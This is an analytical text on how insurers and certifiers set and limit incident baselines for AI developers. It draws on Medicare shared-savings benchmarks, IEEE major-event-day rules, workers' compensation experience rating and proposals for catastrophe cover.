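Every new quarter of data gives an insurer or certifier a reason to change the baseline. An *adjustment limit* restricts how far the baseline, or the premium based on it, may move in one period. Without one, a single bad quarter can more than double a baseline, as Developer A's quarter with 30 incidents did to its weighted mean. But a limit can also keep the baseline wrong for over a year after a real change in risk.

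### Caps, floors and bands

A *cap* limits how far the baseline may rise and a *floor* limits how far it may fall. If the old baseline is *b*, the cap is *c* and the floor is *f*, then

new baseline = min(max(calculated baseline, (1 − *f*) × *b*), (1 + *c*) × *b*).

If the old baseline is 8 incidents a quarter and both rises and falls are limited to 20%, the new baseline must lie between 6.4 and 9.6. Equal percentages aren't quite symmetrical, because a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall turns 8 into about 7.7. The limit on falls would have to be 16.7% to cancel a 20% rise. Some contracts may deliberately use an *asymmetric limit*, which allows faster movement in one direction than the other.

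Unlike a cap, a *band* blocks small changes and lets large ones through. With a 20% band, a baseline of 8 would stay at 8 if the new calculation gave 9, but would move to 12 if it gave 12. A band makes sense if every change means renegotiating a contract, but a cap is better if the parties mostly fear sudden large changes.

The contract also has to specify what happens to the part of a change that a cap blocks. Developer A's weighted mean was 5.3 before its quarter with 30 incidents and 11.5 afterwards. A 20% cap would have held the baseline to 6.4. If the insurer treats the bad quarter as a fluke, it can discard the excess and go on averaging from 6.4, which brings the baseline back to 5.3 two quarters later. If it treats the quarter as real information that should affect the baseline gradually, it can keep calculating the uncapped mean in the background and let the baseline catch up with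 it, reaching 8.2 by the same date.

An insurer can also let the baseline move freely and limit the premium instead. Suppose that incidents cost $20,000 each on average, and the insurer now expects 24 a quarter but may charge for only 9.6. It collects $192,000 towards an expected cost of $480,000. Limiting the premium is better for the insurer than limiting the baseline because it still records 24 expected incidents, so it knows that it is $288,000 short and can set money aside. If it limited the baseline, it would record only 9.6, which would mislead a reinsurer or anyone else who relies on its records. A certifier has no premium to limit, but it can limit the consequences of a bad result, for example by issuing a warning before it withdraws a certificate.

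### Reasons for a limit

Averaging several quarters already provides most of the protection against chance that people often cite when defending limits. Suppose Developer A's true average is 8 incidents a quarter. If the insurer used the latest quarter alone as the new baseline, chance would move the baseline by more than 20% in about 60% of quarters. With a weighted mean that gives the latest quarter 25% of the weight, a baseline of 8 would move that much only if the count were 15 or more, or 1 or fewer, which would happen by chance in about 2% of quarters. So when a limit restricts a baseline that already averages several quarters, a real change is a more likely explanation than chance.

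Stable budgets are a better reason for a limit. A developer that has agreed prices with its customers for the year may be unable to absorb a tripled premium, and a small developer may drop its cover. A limit also reduces what a developer can gain by distorting its record in a single period. However, a developer could still nearly triple its baseline in six quarters by raising it the full 20% each quarter.

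### How Medicare builds a spending benchmark

Medicare uses almost all of these limits in its program for *accountable care organizations*, groups of doctors, hospitals or other providers jointly responsible for the cost and quality of their patients' care. Medicare pays the providers their usual fees. After each year, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, compares spending per patient with a benchmark. If spending is lower, the group gets a share of the savings. If it is higher, groups in the riskier versions of the program repay part of the excess. The program includes 511 groups and 12.6 million patients, according to Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026). It concerns money rather than safety, and its benchmarks are ceilings on spending, so a higher benchmark is easier to meet.

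CMS starts with the group's own spending. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, describes the method for agreements that began in 2024 or later. CMS takes the three years before an agreement, restates the earlier years at third-year prices and adjusts for how sick the patients were. In a first agreement, it gives the oldest year 10% of the weight, the middle year 30% and the latest year 60%. If an invented group spent $11,000, $11,500 and $12,500 per patient after those adjustments, its starting benchmark would be

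0.1 × $11,000 + 0.3 × $11,500 + 0.6 × $12,500 = $12,050.

In later agreements the three years count equally, which would give $11,667.

CMS counts each patient's yearly spending only up to the 99th percentile of national spending, so that a few very expensive patients don't distort these averages. If that cut-off were $200,000, a patient who cost $900,000 would add $40 to the average of a group with 5,000 patients, instead of $180. CMS applies such a cut-off to the benchmark years, the year under review and the regional figures to keep the comparison fair. Medicare still pays the whole hospital bill. An AI insurer could use a similar cut-off to stabilise its baseline, but it would still have to pay losses above the cut-off, up to the policy limit, so it would need a separate charge for them.

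**Regional spending.** CMS next compares the group's spending with spending on similar patients in its region. If the regional patients cost $13,050 each, $1,000 more than the group's, CMS adds 35% of the difference during the first agreement, raising the benchmark to $12,400. The group would then appear to save $350 per patient without changing anything. CMS limits such increases to 5% of national spending per patient and makes no adjustment if the overall result would be negative.

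The "ENHANCED" track lets groups keep up to 75% of their savings. From 2027, CMS will hold the share at 35% in later agreements for low-spending groups in this track, instead of letting it rise to 50%. In a July fact sheet, CMS (2026) said that the average increase had grown, although the proportion of groups receiving one had not, and that these advantages might attract groups to the track whether or not they could cut costs. A certifier that copied the one-way adjustment would relax the target for developers that are already safer than their peers, while letting the least safe keep lenient baselines based on their own records.

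**The yearly trend.** CMS raises the benchmark each year as medical spending grows. Two-thirds of the increase depends on actual growth and one-third on a projection. For actual growth, CMS blends the regional and national rates, and the national rate's weight equals the group's share of the region's eligible patients. A group that treats 30% of them could slow regional growth through its own savings and so lower its own benchmark. Using more of the national rate weakens that link, much as an insurer does when it leaves a developer out of its own peer average. If regional growth is 4%, national growth 5% and the projection 3%, the benchmark rises by

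2/3 × (0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 4%) + 1/3 × 3% = 3.9%.

The projection protects groups from one another's success because it stays the same when they all cut spending and actual growth slows. But the projection could be wrong. National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026) reports that, for agreements starting in 2027 or later, CMS will keep it between 1 percentage point below and 1.5 points above actual national growth. In the example, this would raise the projection from 3% to 4% and add about $41 per patient to the benchmark. The existing rules also let CMS recalculate a group's losses without the projection if that makes the losses smaller.

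An AI insurer could likewise use a projection so that developers don't lose all the benefit when the whole industry gets safer. The projection would probably be poor, though, because the record of AI incidents is short and inconsistent.

CMS also raises the benchmark when a group's patients become sicker, which it measures with a risk score based largely on diagnoses. A group can raise that score by recording diagnoses more thoroughly, even if nobody's health has changed. CMS therefore limits the increase to the growth in a simpler score based on demographics, plus 3 percentage points. If the demographic score grows by 1% and the full score by 7%, CMS counts only 4%. If the patients really are 7% sicker, the group must cover the other 3%, or about $372 per patient on a benchmark of $12,400.

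A developer may argue that its incident rate rose because its customers now use its agents for riskier work. An insurer could accept this argument to the extent that outside facts support it, such as which industries the customers are in, and allow only a small adjustment to the baseline based on the developer's own classification of their tasks.

Other limits apply to payments. An ENHANCED group can choose a band of up to 2% on either side of its benchmark within which it neither receives nor owes anything. Once its savings reach the edge of the band, it shares in all of them, not only the part beyond the band. With a 2% band around $12,400, a group earns nothing for saving $240 per patient but up to $187.50 for saving $250. An AI contract should avoid such a jump in payment, because a developer just short of the threshold could gain a great deal by reclassifying one or two incidents. CMS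 also caps what the group can receive at 20% of its benchmark and what it can owe at 15%. A group would have to cut spending by more than a quarter to reach the 20% cap, so that cap mainly guards against extreme results.

### Rebasing and credit for earlier savings

At the start of each new agreement, normally after five years, CMS recomputes the benchmark from more recent data, a step called *rebasing*. If the invented group has cut its spending from $12,400 to $11,800, a new benchmark based on its own record would be only $11,800 (ignoring price growth). The group would have to cut spending again to earn anything, which weakens its reason to make the first cut.

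CMS therefore gives back 50% of a group's average saving over the previous three years, or 75% for agreements that start in 2027 or later. A group that saved $600 a year gets a credit of $300 at the 50% rate and $450 at the 75% rate. CMS applies only the largest of this credit, the regional adjustment, and an adjustment for groups with many low-income patients.

For a low-spending ENHANCED group, the new rules can therefore produce a lower benchmark despite the more generous credit. The table assumes national spending of $12,000 per patient, regional spending of $13,050 and no other adjustments:

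| Second agreement | Old rules | Rules from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Group's own spending | $11,800 | $11,800 |
| Regional adjustment | $600 (50% of the gap, limited by the 5% cap) | $438 (35% of the gap) |
| Credit for earlier savings | $300 | $450 |
| New benchmark, using the larger of the two | $12,400 | $12,250 |

If the group's spending had matched its region's, it would have received no regional adjustment, and its benchmark would instead have risen from $12,100 to $12,250. Legal 500 advises low-spending ENHANCED groups to model the combined effect before they renew. An insurer whose formula combines several limits and credits should also model them together, because changing one can have the opposite of the intended effect on some policyholders.

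A group that overspent gets no corresponding deduction. If it spent $600 above its benchmark in all three years, CMS bases the starting benchmark for the next agreement on that higher spending.

The official results look good. Health Capital Consultants' *2027 Proposed Physician Fee Schedule Cuts Payments* reports that 75% of the 476 groups in the program earned payments in 2024, totaling $4.1 billion, and that Medicare's net savings were about $2.5 billion. Net savings were again $2.5 billion in 2025, the highest so far according to LaPointe (2026), in *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*, and Minemyer (2026), in *Medicare Shared Savings Program saved $2.5B last year*.

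These figures are weak evidence that the program reduces spending, because CMS measures savings against the benchmarks. The $2.5 billion is about $200 for each of the 12.6 million patients, or less than 2% of $12,400. If the benchmarks overestimated what patients would otherwise have cost by that amount, Medicare saved nothing. CMS also delayed the 2025 calculation until November 2026 to apply the new minimum for the projection to groups already in the program. Wherever this raised a benchmark, it increased the measured savings without changing anyone's care. An independent evaluation would have to compare the groups' patients with similar patients outside the program.

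### What a slow baseline costs

Limits of a few percent work for Medicare because spending per patient seldom changes suddenly. An AI developer's risk can change much faster. Suppose Developer A releases a new model and its expected incidents rise at once from 8 to 24 a quarter. The insurer recognises the change immediately, but the contract lets the baseline rise by only 20% a quarter.

| Quarter after release | Expected incidents | Baseline | Unpriced incidents | Running total |
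|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 24 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 24 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 24 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 24 | 19.9 | 4.1 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 24 | 23.9 | 0.1 | 48.7 |

Over six quarters, about 49 expected incidents go unpriced, roughly two quarters' worth at the new rate. More than half of them come in the first two quarters. With a 10% cap, the baseline would take twelve quarters to catch up, leaving about 101 incidents unpriced. With a 50% cap, it would take three quarters and leave 18 unpriced. The developer may well have replaced the model by the time a tightly capped baseline catches up.

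Averaging also causes delay. If there were no cap but the insurer used the weighted mean and updated it after each quarter, the expected shortfall would be 16 incidents in the first quarter, 12 in the second, 9 in the third and so on, adding up to 64. An insurer that uses both a cap and averaging should test them together, because their delays combine.

If the limit applies to an insurance premium, the insurer bears the cost at first. At $20,000 an incident, it pays out about $974,000 more than it charged for. It may try to recover the money by keeping Developer A's premium high afterwards, but Developer A can then move to another insurer. The loss may then fall on the remaining policyholders or, if the insurer fails, on the people with claims. Developer A also has less reason to restrict the new model, because for over a year its premium doesn't reflect the added risk.

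The insurer can charge for the limit in advance. If there is a 10% chance each year of a jump like this one, the 20% cap leaves the insurer with an average of 4.9 unpriced incidents per year of cover. These cost about $97,000, or 15% of the $640,000 that Developer A's incidents would normally cost in a year. A developer that values a stable budget might pay this. But the price depends on the chance of a jump, which is very hard to estimate, so the contract might instead suspend the limit when the model's capabilities change sharply.

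Under a certificate, the slow baseline means that Developer A fails, because it now has 24 incidents a quarter against an allowance of 9.6. If the certifier acts on the result, Developer A has to fix the model, restrict it or lose the certificate. If the certifier waits for an annual review, people continue to be harmed in the meantime, and unlike an insurer they have received no premium for taking on the risk.

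The public loses more clearly when a certificate's baseline is slow to fall. Suppose better safeguards cut Developer A's expected incidents from 24 a quarter to 8, but the certifier may lower the baseline by only 20% a quarter. The allowance then falls to 19.2, 15.4, 12.3 and 9.8 before it reaches 8. Over those four quarters, Developer A could let its safeguards slip, have about 25 more incidents than it would with the better safeguards, and still pass.

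### Limits that depend on direction

Certification and insurance call for opposite limits. For a certifier, a higher baseline means tolerating more incidents, so it makes sense for the baseline to fall quickly and rise slowly. For an insurer, a higher baseline means a higher expected loss, and the insurer has to raise its prices quickly to stay solvent. It can lower them slowly, although competition from other insurers limits how long it can overcharge a developer that has become safer.

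An insurer and a certifier therefore shouldn't share a baseline after either has limited how far it can move. When Developer A's expected incidents jump from 8 to 24, a certifier that allows rises of 5% a quarter would use 8.4, and premiums based on that figure would be ruinous for the insurer. If the certifier adopted the insurer's 24, it would approve three times as many incidents as before. They can share the estimate made before any limit is applied, and each can then apply its own limit to the premium or the certificate.

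Medicare's asymmetric limits mostly favour the groups it is judging. CMS drops negative regional adjustments, forgives past overspending when it rebases and allows its projection to be too high by more than it can be too low. This is understandable, since CMS wants groups to join the program and stay. Legal 500 reports that CMS expects all its changes for 2027 together to raise payments to the groups, net of their repayments, by about $1.1 billion a year on average. Taxpayers can fund these payments if they think it worthwhile, but a private insurer would have to recover the cost from its customers. A certifier running a voluntary scheme would face similar pressure to be lenient, since developers can leave if the standard becomes too strict.

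One objection to limits that tighten quickly and loosen slowly is that a lucky quarter can set the standard for years. Suppose that Developer A's true average stays at 8 incidents a quarter, and that the certifier lowers the baseline to any count below it but raises it by at most 5% a quarter. Developer A has about a 4% chance of recording three or fewer incidents in any one quarter, and a 29% chance of doing so at least once in two years. After a quarter with three incidents, the baseline would need more than five years to climb back to 8, and another lucky quarter could lower it again. Developer A would fail repeatedly even though its safety had never changed. Similarly, an insurer that raises prices quickly and lowers them slowly can keep overcharging a developer after an unlucky quarter.

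The objection is right about a rule that reacts to single quarters, but a certifier can require better evidence before it tightens the baseline. It could check once a year and tighten only if the four-quarter total is 22 or less, compared with the expected 32. Luck alone would produce a total that low about 4% of the time. A total of 22 would lower the quarterly baseline to 5.5 instead of 3. The certifier could also tighten by only half the apparent improvement, to 6.75, and wait for another year's data before going further. Both precautions delay the response to a real improvement, but a certifier can accept that delay more easily than an insurer can accept a slow response to rising losses.

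A fixed safety limit offers further protection. If the certifier has decided that five incidents a quarter would be acceptable for Developer A's level of activity, it can refuse to lower the baseline below five, so that a run of luck can't push the target any lower. This works only if the certifier has set that level independently of the developer's record.

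## Which observations should a baseline leave out?

An adjustment limit only slows the effect of a bad quarter on the baseline. An insurer or certifier can also leave extreme observations out of the baseline, or count them only in part. In Developer A's record, the quarter with 30 incidents is the obvious candidate, since the other seven quarters had between 3 and 7.

### Trimming, winsorizing and loss limits

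*Trimming* means leaving the most extreme observations out of the calculation. *Winsorizing* means replacing them with the nearest value that remains. If the insurer treats Developer A's highest and lowest quarters as extreme, the two methods give almost the same result:

| Method | Quarterly incidents used | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 6, 4, 5, 7, 4, 30, 5, 3 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 6, 4, 5, 7, 4, 5 | 5.2 |
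| Winsorized mean | 6, 4, 5, 7, 4, 7, 5, 4 | 5.25 |

A *per-claim loss limit* caps how much of each claim's cost counts toward the baseline. Suppose that Developer A's 64 incidents cost $1.28 million in total: 63 cost $10,000 each, and one in the second quarter cost $650,000. With a limit of $100,000 per claim, the insurer counts only $730,000, and the average quarterly cost falls from $160,000 to $91,250. Trimming by incident count would have kept the second quarter, which had only four incidents. The loss limit doesn't affect the quarter with 30 incidents unless the contract treats incidents with a common cause, such as a faulty update, as a single claim.

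A certifier has reason to drop the bad quarter. Keeping it sets the target at 8 incidents, so a later quarter with 7 counts as an improvement even though it only matches the worst of the ordinary quarters. Dropping it lowers the target to the trimmed mean of 5.2, which makes the same later quarter 35% worse than expected.

Dropping the quarter can be expensive for an insurer. At an average of $20,000 per incident, the expected cost per quarter is about $103,000 using the trimmed mean and $160,000 using the plain mean. If such quarters keep coming at the same pace, an insurer that uses the trimmed mean will undercharge by about $227,000 a year.

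The right figure depends on how often such a quarter recurs. The seven ordinary quarters average 4.9 incidents. The long-run average is 8 if a quarter with 30 incidents occurs once every two years, and 5.2 if it occurs once every 20 years. Developer A's two-year record is too short to show how often such quarters occur, because even an event that happens once in 20 years has about a 9% chance of appearing in any two-year period. The insurer has to find out what caused the 30 incidents and whether the cause is still there.

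Trimming equally from both ends does little harm when values are spread symmetrically around the mean. Incident counts and costs are lopsided because they can't fall below zero but can rise very high, so their trimmed mean will usually be lower than the true average.

The insurer or certifier must apply the same method to both the baseline and the later record, as Medicare does with its cut-off for costly patients. Suppose Developer A's next eight quarters exactly repeat the last eight. Trimming only the later record would make performance appear to improve by 35%, while trimming only the baseline would make it appear to deteriorate by 55%.

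### How an outlier hides the next one

An extreme quarter also makes further extreme quarters harder to detect, an effect statisticians call *masking*. The quarter with 30 incidents raised Developer A's third alert level, set at the mean plus three standard deviations, to about 33, so another quarter with 30 wouldn't trigger it. Without that quarter, the level would be about 8.6.

Masking is worst in short records. In a set of eight observations, no single value can be more than √7, or about 2.65, standard deviations above the mean, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. Even if Developer A had reported 30,000 incidents in its sixth quarter, a three-standard-deviation test on the whole record wouldn't have flagged that quarter. Such a test can flag an observation only if the record has at least 11.

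An alert threshold based on medians avoids the problem. Developer A's median is 5 incidents, and the median distance from that figure is 1. Multiplying this distance by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation in normally distributed data, so a threshold three of these units above the median is 5 + 3 × 1.48 = 9.4. The threshold would be the same if the bad quarter had had 30,000 incidents, and nobody has to decide which quarter to leave out. An insurer can use medians to decide when to investigate, but it shouldn't use them to set a premium, because it would have to pay for all 30,000 incidents.

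### Major event days in electricity

Electricity regulators face a similar problem with storms. They judge a utility partly by its System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI), the average number of minutes its customers go without power. If a utility has 2,000 customers and a fault cuts off 700 of them for 200 minutes, its SAIDI rises by 70 minutes. A single hurricane can add more minutes than the rest of the year combined and hide any trend in the utility's ordinary performance.

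In its guide to reliability indices, IEEE (2012), the engineers' professional association, sets out a procedure for separating such days from the rest:

1. Collect the daily SAIDI for the past five years, leaving out days with no interruptions.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each value.
3. Calculate the mean of the logarithms, α, and their standard deviation, β.
4. Set the threshold at *T* = exp(α + 2.5β).
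5. Classify any day in the next year that exceeds *T* as a *major event day*, leave it out of the ordinary indices, and analyse and report it separately.

The logarithms matter because most days have few outage minutes and some have a great many. The logarithms of such values are often close to a normal distribution, in which about 0.6% of values lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. At that rate, there would be 2.3 major event days a year.

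IEEE's example uses one month of artificial data with α = −0.555 and β = 1.90, which gives a threshold of about 67 minutes. One day in the following January has 237 minutes, so the utility sets it aside, and the month's total falls from 287 minutes to 50.

The effect on real records is also large. At Inter-County Energy, a Kentucky utility, four major event days in 2008 accounted for 86 of the 183 minutes the average customer spent without power (Graham, 2009). Across the United States in 2015, investor-owned utilities averaged 237 minutes with major events and 136 without, while city-owned utilities averaged 115 and 50 (Berkeley Lab, 2018). The rule excludes roughly half the time customers spent without power, which would be indefensible if utilities didn't also have to report those days.

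The rule is fairly resistant to masking, mainly because five years contain so many days. If every customer of the utility in IEEE's example lost power for a week, the outage would count as a single day of 10,080 minutes and raise the threshold from a full five-year record by only about 4%. On Developer A's eight quarters, by contrast, the same formula gives a threshold of 31 incidents with the bad quarter and 9 without it. With the bad quarter included, another quarter with 30 incidents would still fall below the threshold, so an AI insurer that borrowed the formula would need far more than quarterly data.

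Applied to daily data, the formula leaves out days with no events, and a developer may have no serious incidents on most days. If the developer starts recording trivial incidents on days that would otherwise have no events, those small values enter the calculation and can shift the threshold, even though the number of serious incidents hasn't changed.

Critics have also questioned the rule's assumption that a utility's daily figures are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Billinton and Acharya (2006), in *Major event day segmentation*, argued that this can't be assumed automatically. The 2012 guide makes log-normality a condition for using the method. A later evaluation, *Evaluating the Performance of the IEEE Standard 1366 Method for Identifying Major Event Days*, confirmed that some utilities' records depart from what the rule's designers expected. But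 it found no alternative that was better for every utility. Each made the yearly figures steadier for some and more erratic for others, sometimes dramatically.

The justification for the rule only partly applies to AI. A utility can't prevent a hurricane, although it can cut back trees and repair lines quickly. An AI developer usually has more control over its worst days, because it decides what its agents may do and how quickly it can shut them down.

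### Splitting claims in workers' compensation

Workers' compensation insurers in most American states count a small part of each large loss instead of excluding it. They multiply an employer's standard premium by a *modification factor*, or mod, based on the employer's past claims. A mod of 1.25 turns a premium of $100,000 into $125,000. *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a 2021 guide from the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), describes the method. NCCI calculates mods for most states.

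The calculation divides each claim at a *split point*, which was $18,000 in most states in 2021. The part up to the split point is the *primary loss* and the rest is the *excess loss*. Each state also caps how much of a single claim counts. With a cap of $250,000, a $500,000 injury counts as $18,000 of primary loss and $232,000 of excess loss, and the other $250,000 doesn't count.

The formula is

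mod = [*A*ₚ + *W* × *A*ₑ + (1 − *W*) × *E*ₑ + *B*] / (*E* + *B*).

*A*ₚ and *A*ₑ are the employer's actual primary and excess losses, *E*ₑ is the expected excess loss for such an employer, and *E* is its total expected loss. *W*, the weight on actual excess losses, is small for small employers. *B*, the "ballast", keeps the mod from moving far from 1.

In NCCI's example, the employer has expected losses of $176,190, of which $120,018 are excess losses. Its actual losses are $68,584 primary and $31,985 excess. With *W* = 0.14 and *B* = $47,400,

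mod = (68,584 + 0.14 × 31,985 + 0.86 × 120,018 + 47,400) / (176,190 + 47,400) = 1.00.

The employer's total losses were 43% lower than expected, but it gets no discount because its primary losses were 22% higher than expected. For this employer, a $500,000 injury adds $50,480 to the top of the fraction, about as much as ten injuries costing $5,000 each.

NCCI's reason is that chance affects how much an accident costs more than it affects whether the accident happens. A fatal accident costs far more in survivor benefits if the worker was young and had a spouse and three children than if the worker was in their fifties with no dependents, even if the employer was equally careless.

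Evans (2015) describes tests of the method in an article on NCCI's review of its rating plan. NCCI sorted employers into five groups by their mods and compared each group's later losses with its premiums. For policies from 2006, mods with a split point of $15,000 eliminated all but about 2% of the variation between groups. With a split point of $50,000, which counts much more of each large claim in full, 87% of the variation remained. For policies from 2002, a $50,000 split point did slightly worse than having no mods. NCCI did not change how it set *W* and *B* for these tests, so a high split point might have worked better with a different method. Even so, the tests are good evidence that an insurer can predict routine losses better by discounting large ones.

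The main criticism is that the split point stayed at $5,000 for about two decades while the average claim became much more expensive, so a growing share of each ordinary claim counted as excess loss. Insurance Journal (2013) reported actuaries' complaint that mods no longer rewarded good employers or penalized bad ones enough. NCCI raised the split point to $10,000 in 2013 and planned further increases before indexing it to claim costs. An AI insurer should expect the same problem, perhaps sooner. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

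The workers' compensation scheme also counts only 30% of any claim that involves medical costs alone. This gives employers less reason to pay small bills themselves and keep the injuries out of their records. An AI insurer could give minor incidents a low weight so that developers lose little by reporting them.

### Credibility with limited losses

The same formula can be written with separate credibility weights for primary and excess losses:

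mod = 1 + *Z*ₚ × (*A*ₚ − *E*ₚ) / *E* + *Z*ₑ × (*A*ₑ − *E*ₑ) / *E*,

where *E*ₚ is the expected primary loss. In NCCI's example, *Z*ₚ is 0.79 and *Z*ₑ is 0.11, so the employer's own record counts about seven times as much for primary losses as for excess losses. *Parametrizing Experience Rating*, which derives the formula, assumes that expected primary and excess losses are uncorrelated. It defends this assumption as useful rather than true. Companies with more accidents will usually have more expensive ones as well.

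Actuaries use the term *robust credibility* for methods that reduce the influence of extreme values on a credibility estimate. In one version, the insurer limits the extreme values, blends the limited records, and then charges the whole group for the amount removed. Suppose winsorizing lowers the mean for Developer A's peers from 10 incidents a quarter to 8, and Developer A's own winsorized mean is 5.25. With a credibility weight of 0.5, Developer A's limited baseline is 0.5 × 5.25 + 0.5 × 8 ≈ 6.6. If winsorizing removed an average of 2 incidents a quarter across the whole group, the insurer adds 2 and charges for 8.6.

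Pennsylvania's workers' compensation rules cap how much of the loss from a single accident counts toward a policyholder's premium. PCRB's *Section VI Rating Procedure*, from the state's rating bureau, adds a "limit charge" for the losses above that cap. An insurer can therefore keep one extreme claim from dominating a policyholder's premium without undercharging its customers as a whole.

Spreading a very large loss works much better in a large group. If Developer A's bad quarter had 300 incidents instead of 30, the extra 270 would add 0.03 incidents a quarter to each member's charge in a group of 1,000. In a group of five, they would add 6.8 to each member's charge, almost doubling Developer A's premium again. There are too few frontier developers for an insurer to spread such a loss thinly.

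### When the extremes carry most of the harm

Excluding extreme events is reasonable if they account for a modest share of the harm, or if someone else has priced them. Frontier AI may meet neither condition. Suppose Developer A's ordinary incidents cost $640,000 a year, and it also has the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from the earlier example. Ordinary incidents then make up only 6% of its expected damage, so an insurer or certifier could estimate them perfectly and still miss the other 94%.

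The share of expected losses that trimming removes depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). If *a* is greater than 1, the largest 1% of losses make up 0.01^(1 − 1/*a*) of the expected total, which is 10% when *a* is 2 and 66% when *a* is 1.1. Nobody has enough AI claims to estimate *a*, and an insurer that trims the largest claims before estimating it will underestimate the risk.

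The argument that severity is mostly luck is also weaker for AI. An employer doesn't choose its workers' ages or number of children with accident costs in mind, but a developer decides whether an agent needs approval to delete a database. If the insurer heavily discounts expensive incidents, the developer gets little credit for safeguards that limit damage once something goes wrong. One costly injury is also weak evidence of how often an employer's other workers will get hurt, whereas one costly failure by an AI model may reveal a flaw in every copy. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so such a flaw could affect many policyholders at once.

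A defender of trimming can reply that a routine baseline is meant to measure ordinary performance, not catastrophic risk. Including one extreme event would make it useless for that purpose for years, and still wouldn't give a good estimate of how likely the next catastrophe is. On this view, the insurer should leave extreme events out of the routine baseline, but have each one investigated separately and cover it under a separate catastrophe policy. The electricity rule already requires separate analysis of major event days.

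The reply is persuasive if both the investigation and the cover exist. The investigation should establish whether the cause could recur, how much worse the outcome could have been, and whether other models share the flaw. If the cause remains, the insurer should raise its estimate of catastrophic risk even though the routine baseline stays the same. The investigator should also examine near misses that could have become catastrophes.

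### Does separate catastrophe cover exist?

Such cover for extreme AI losses was still mostly a proposal in mid-2026. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) says that the market cannot provide liability insurance for these losses, because insurers lack a stable loss history and one event could exceed any insurer's capital. In July, Trout and colleagues wrote that covering society-wide risks would require new institutions, possibly including a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

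Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a specialised *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major AI developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Members would have a reason to monitor one another, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. Trout thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form unless governments require developers to buy this insurance. The mandate would also have to stop a developer from setting up its own insurer. A mutual would still spread risk poorly. If five members shared a $10 billion loss equally, each would owe $2 billion, and if they all had the same flaw, they might all have losses in the same year.

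*Catastrophe bonds* bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put up collateral, which a separate legal entity holds in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the collateral goes towards the damage and the investors lose their money. Such bonds already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers proposes them for AI and suggests five developers might each pay $10 million a year. It assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and a return of 10% to 14%, so the $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover.

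That is at most 5% of a $10 billion loss. It is also expensive, because developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. The 2% figure is an assumption, so the bond market would still depend on someone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they couldn't estimate the risk, or because an AI disaster would probably also hurt their technology shares.

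Choosing the event that triggers a payout is also difficult. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. One based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payouts, but they might not match the actual harm. One based on industry-wide losses would avoid disputes over which developer was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful. AI Frontiers proposes offsetting this by charging more to developers with poor safety ratings.

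The strongest precedent for a *state backstop* is terrorism insurance. When private cover collapsed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, construction stalled and airlines stopped flying, and the American government later agreed to share future insured losses. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew as suddenly. A government can pay far more than a mutual or a bond, but a free guarantee gives developers less reason to prevent a disaster. The government should therefore charge developers for the guarantee, which again requires estimating the risk.

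Until one of these forms of cover exists on a sufficient scale, victims will bear much of the loss from catastrophes left out of the premium. Separate cover should begin where the ordinary policy stops. If the ordinary policy covers losses up to $50 million and the bond pays only for those above $1 billion, nobody has priced the losses in between.

### Who should decide what counts as extreme?

Before IEEE adopted its formula, utilities used lists of event types and measures such as the percentage of customers affected. These produced inconsistent classifications, and IEEE wanted a rule that treated all utilities alike. Since IEEE (2004) introduced the formula, utilities have calculated the threshold at the end of each year for use in the next, before they know which days will be bad.

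IEEE couldn't find a similar rule for catastrophes. The methods it tried flagged catastrophic days far too often at many utilities. Leaving those days out of the threshold calculation also greatly increased the number of major event days at some utilities over the next five years. IEEE therefore recommends that regulators and utilities decide how to treat catastrophes company by company. This is a reasonable compromise for a regulated utility, but it gives a company with a lot at stake a say in which of its failures count.

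In workers' compensation, NCCI proposes the values used in the rating formula and state regulators review them. The filing in the Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Order NCCI Item E-1409*, for example, revised the split point, the cap on each claim and the credibility settings, but did not change the formula. New values can still change how past injuries count. According to the broker AssuredPartners' *NCCI changes to 2024 experience mod rating data*, when Louisiana's split point rose from $18,500 to $38,000, the new figure also applied to earlier injuries. A $30,000 injury that had been partly excess loss therefore became entirely primary loss. Expected primary losses can rise too, so employers as a group need not pay more, but a particular employer may pay more or less for accidents it can no longer prevent.

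For AI, the insurer or certifier should set the threshold before the period begins, and an outside auditor should decide which incidents exceed it. The threshold should depend on the size of the harm, not its cause, because a developer can blame almost any serious incident on an unusual attacker, a careless customer or another company's software, and then call it exceptional. If the threshold is in dollars, the contract should specify how it will rise with average claim costs.

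Deciding which quarters to exclude after seeing the results would favour the developer even if it were honest, because it will ask to exclude its worst quarter and never its best. Suppose its true average is 8 incidents a quarter and the counts vary only by chance. If it can remove the worst of every eight quarters, the rest will average about 7.4, so its record will look 7% or 8% better with no change in safety.

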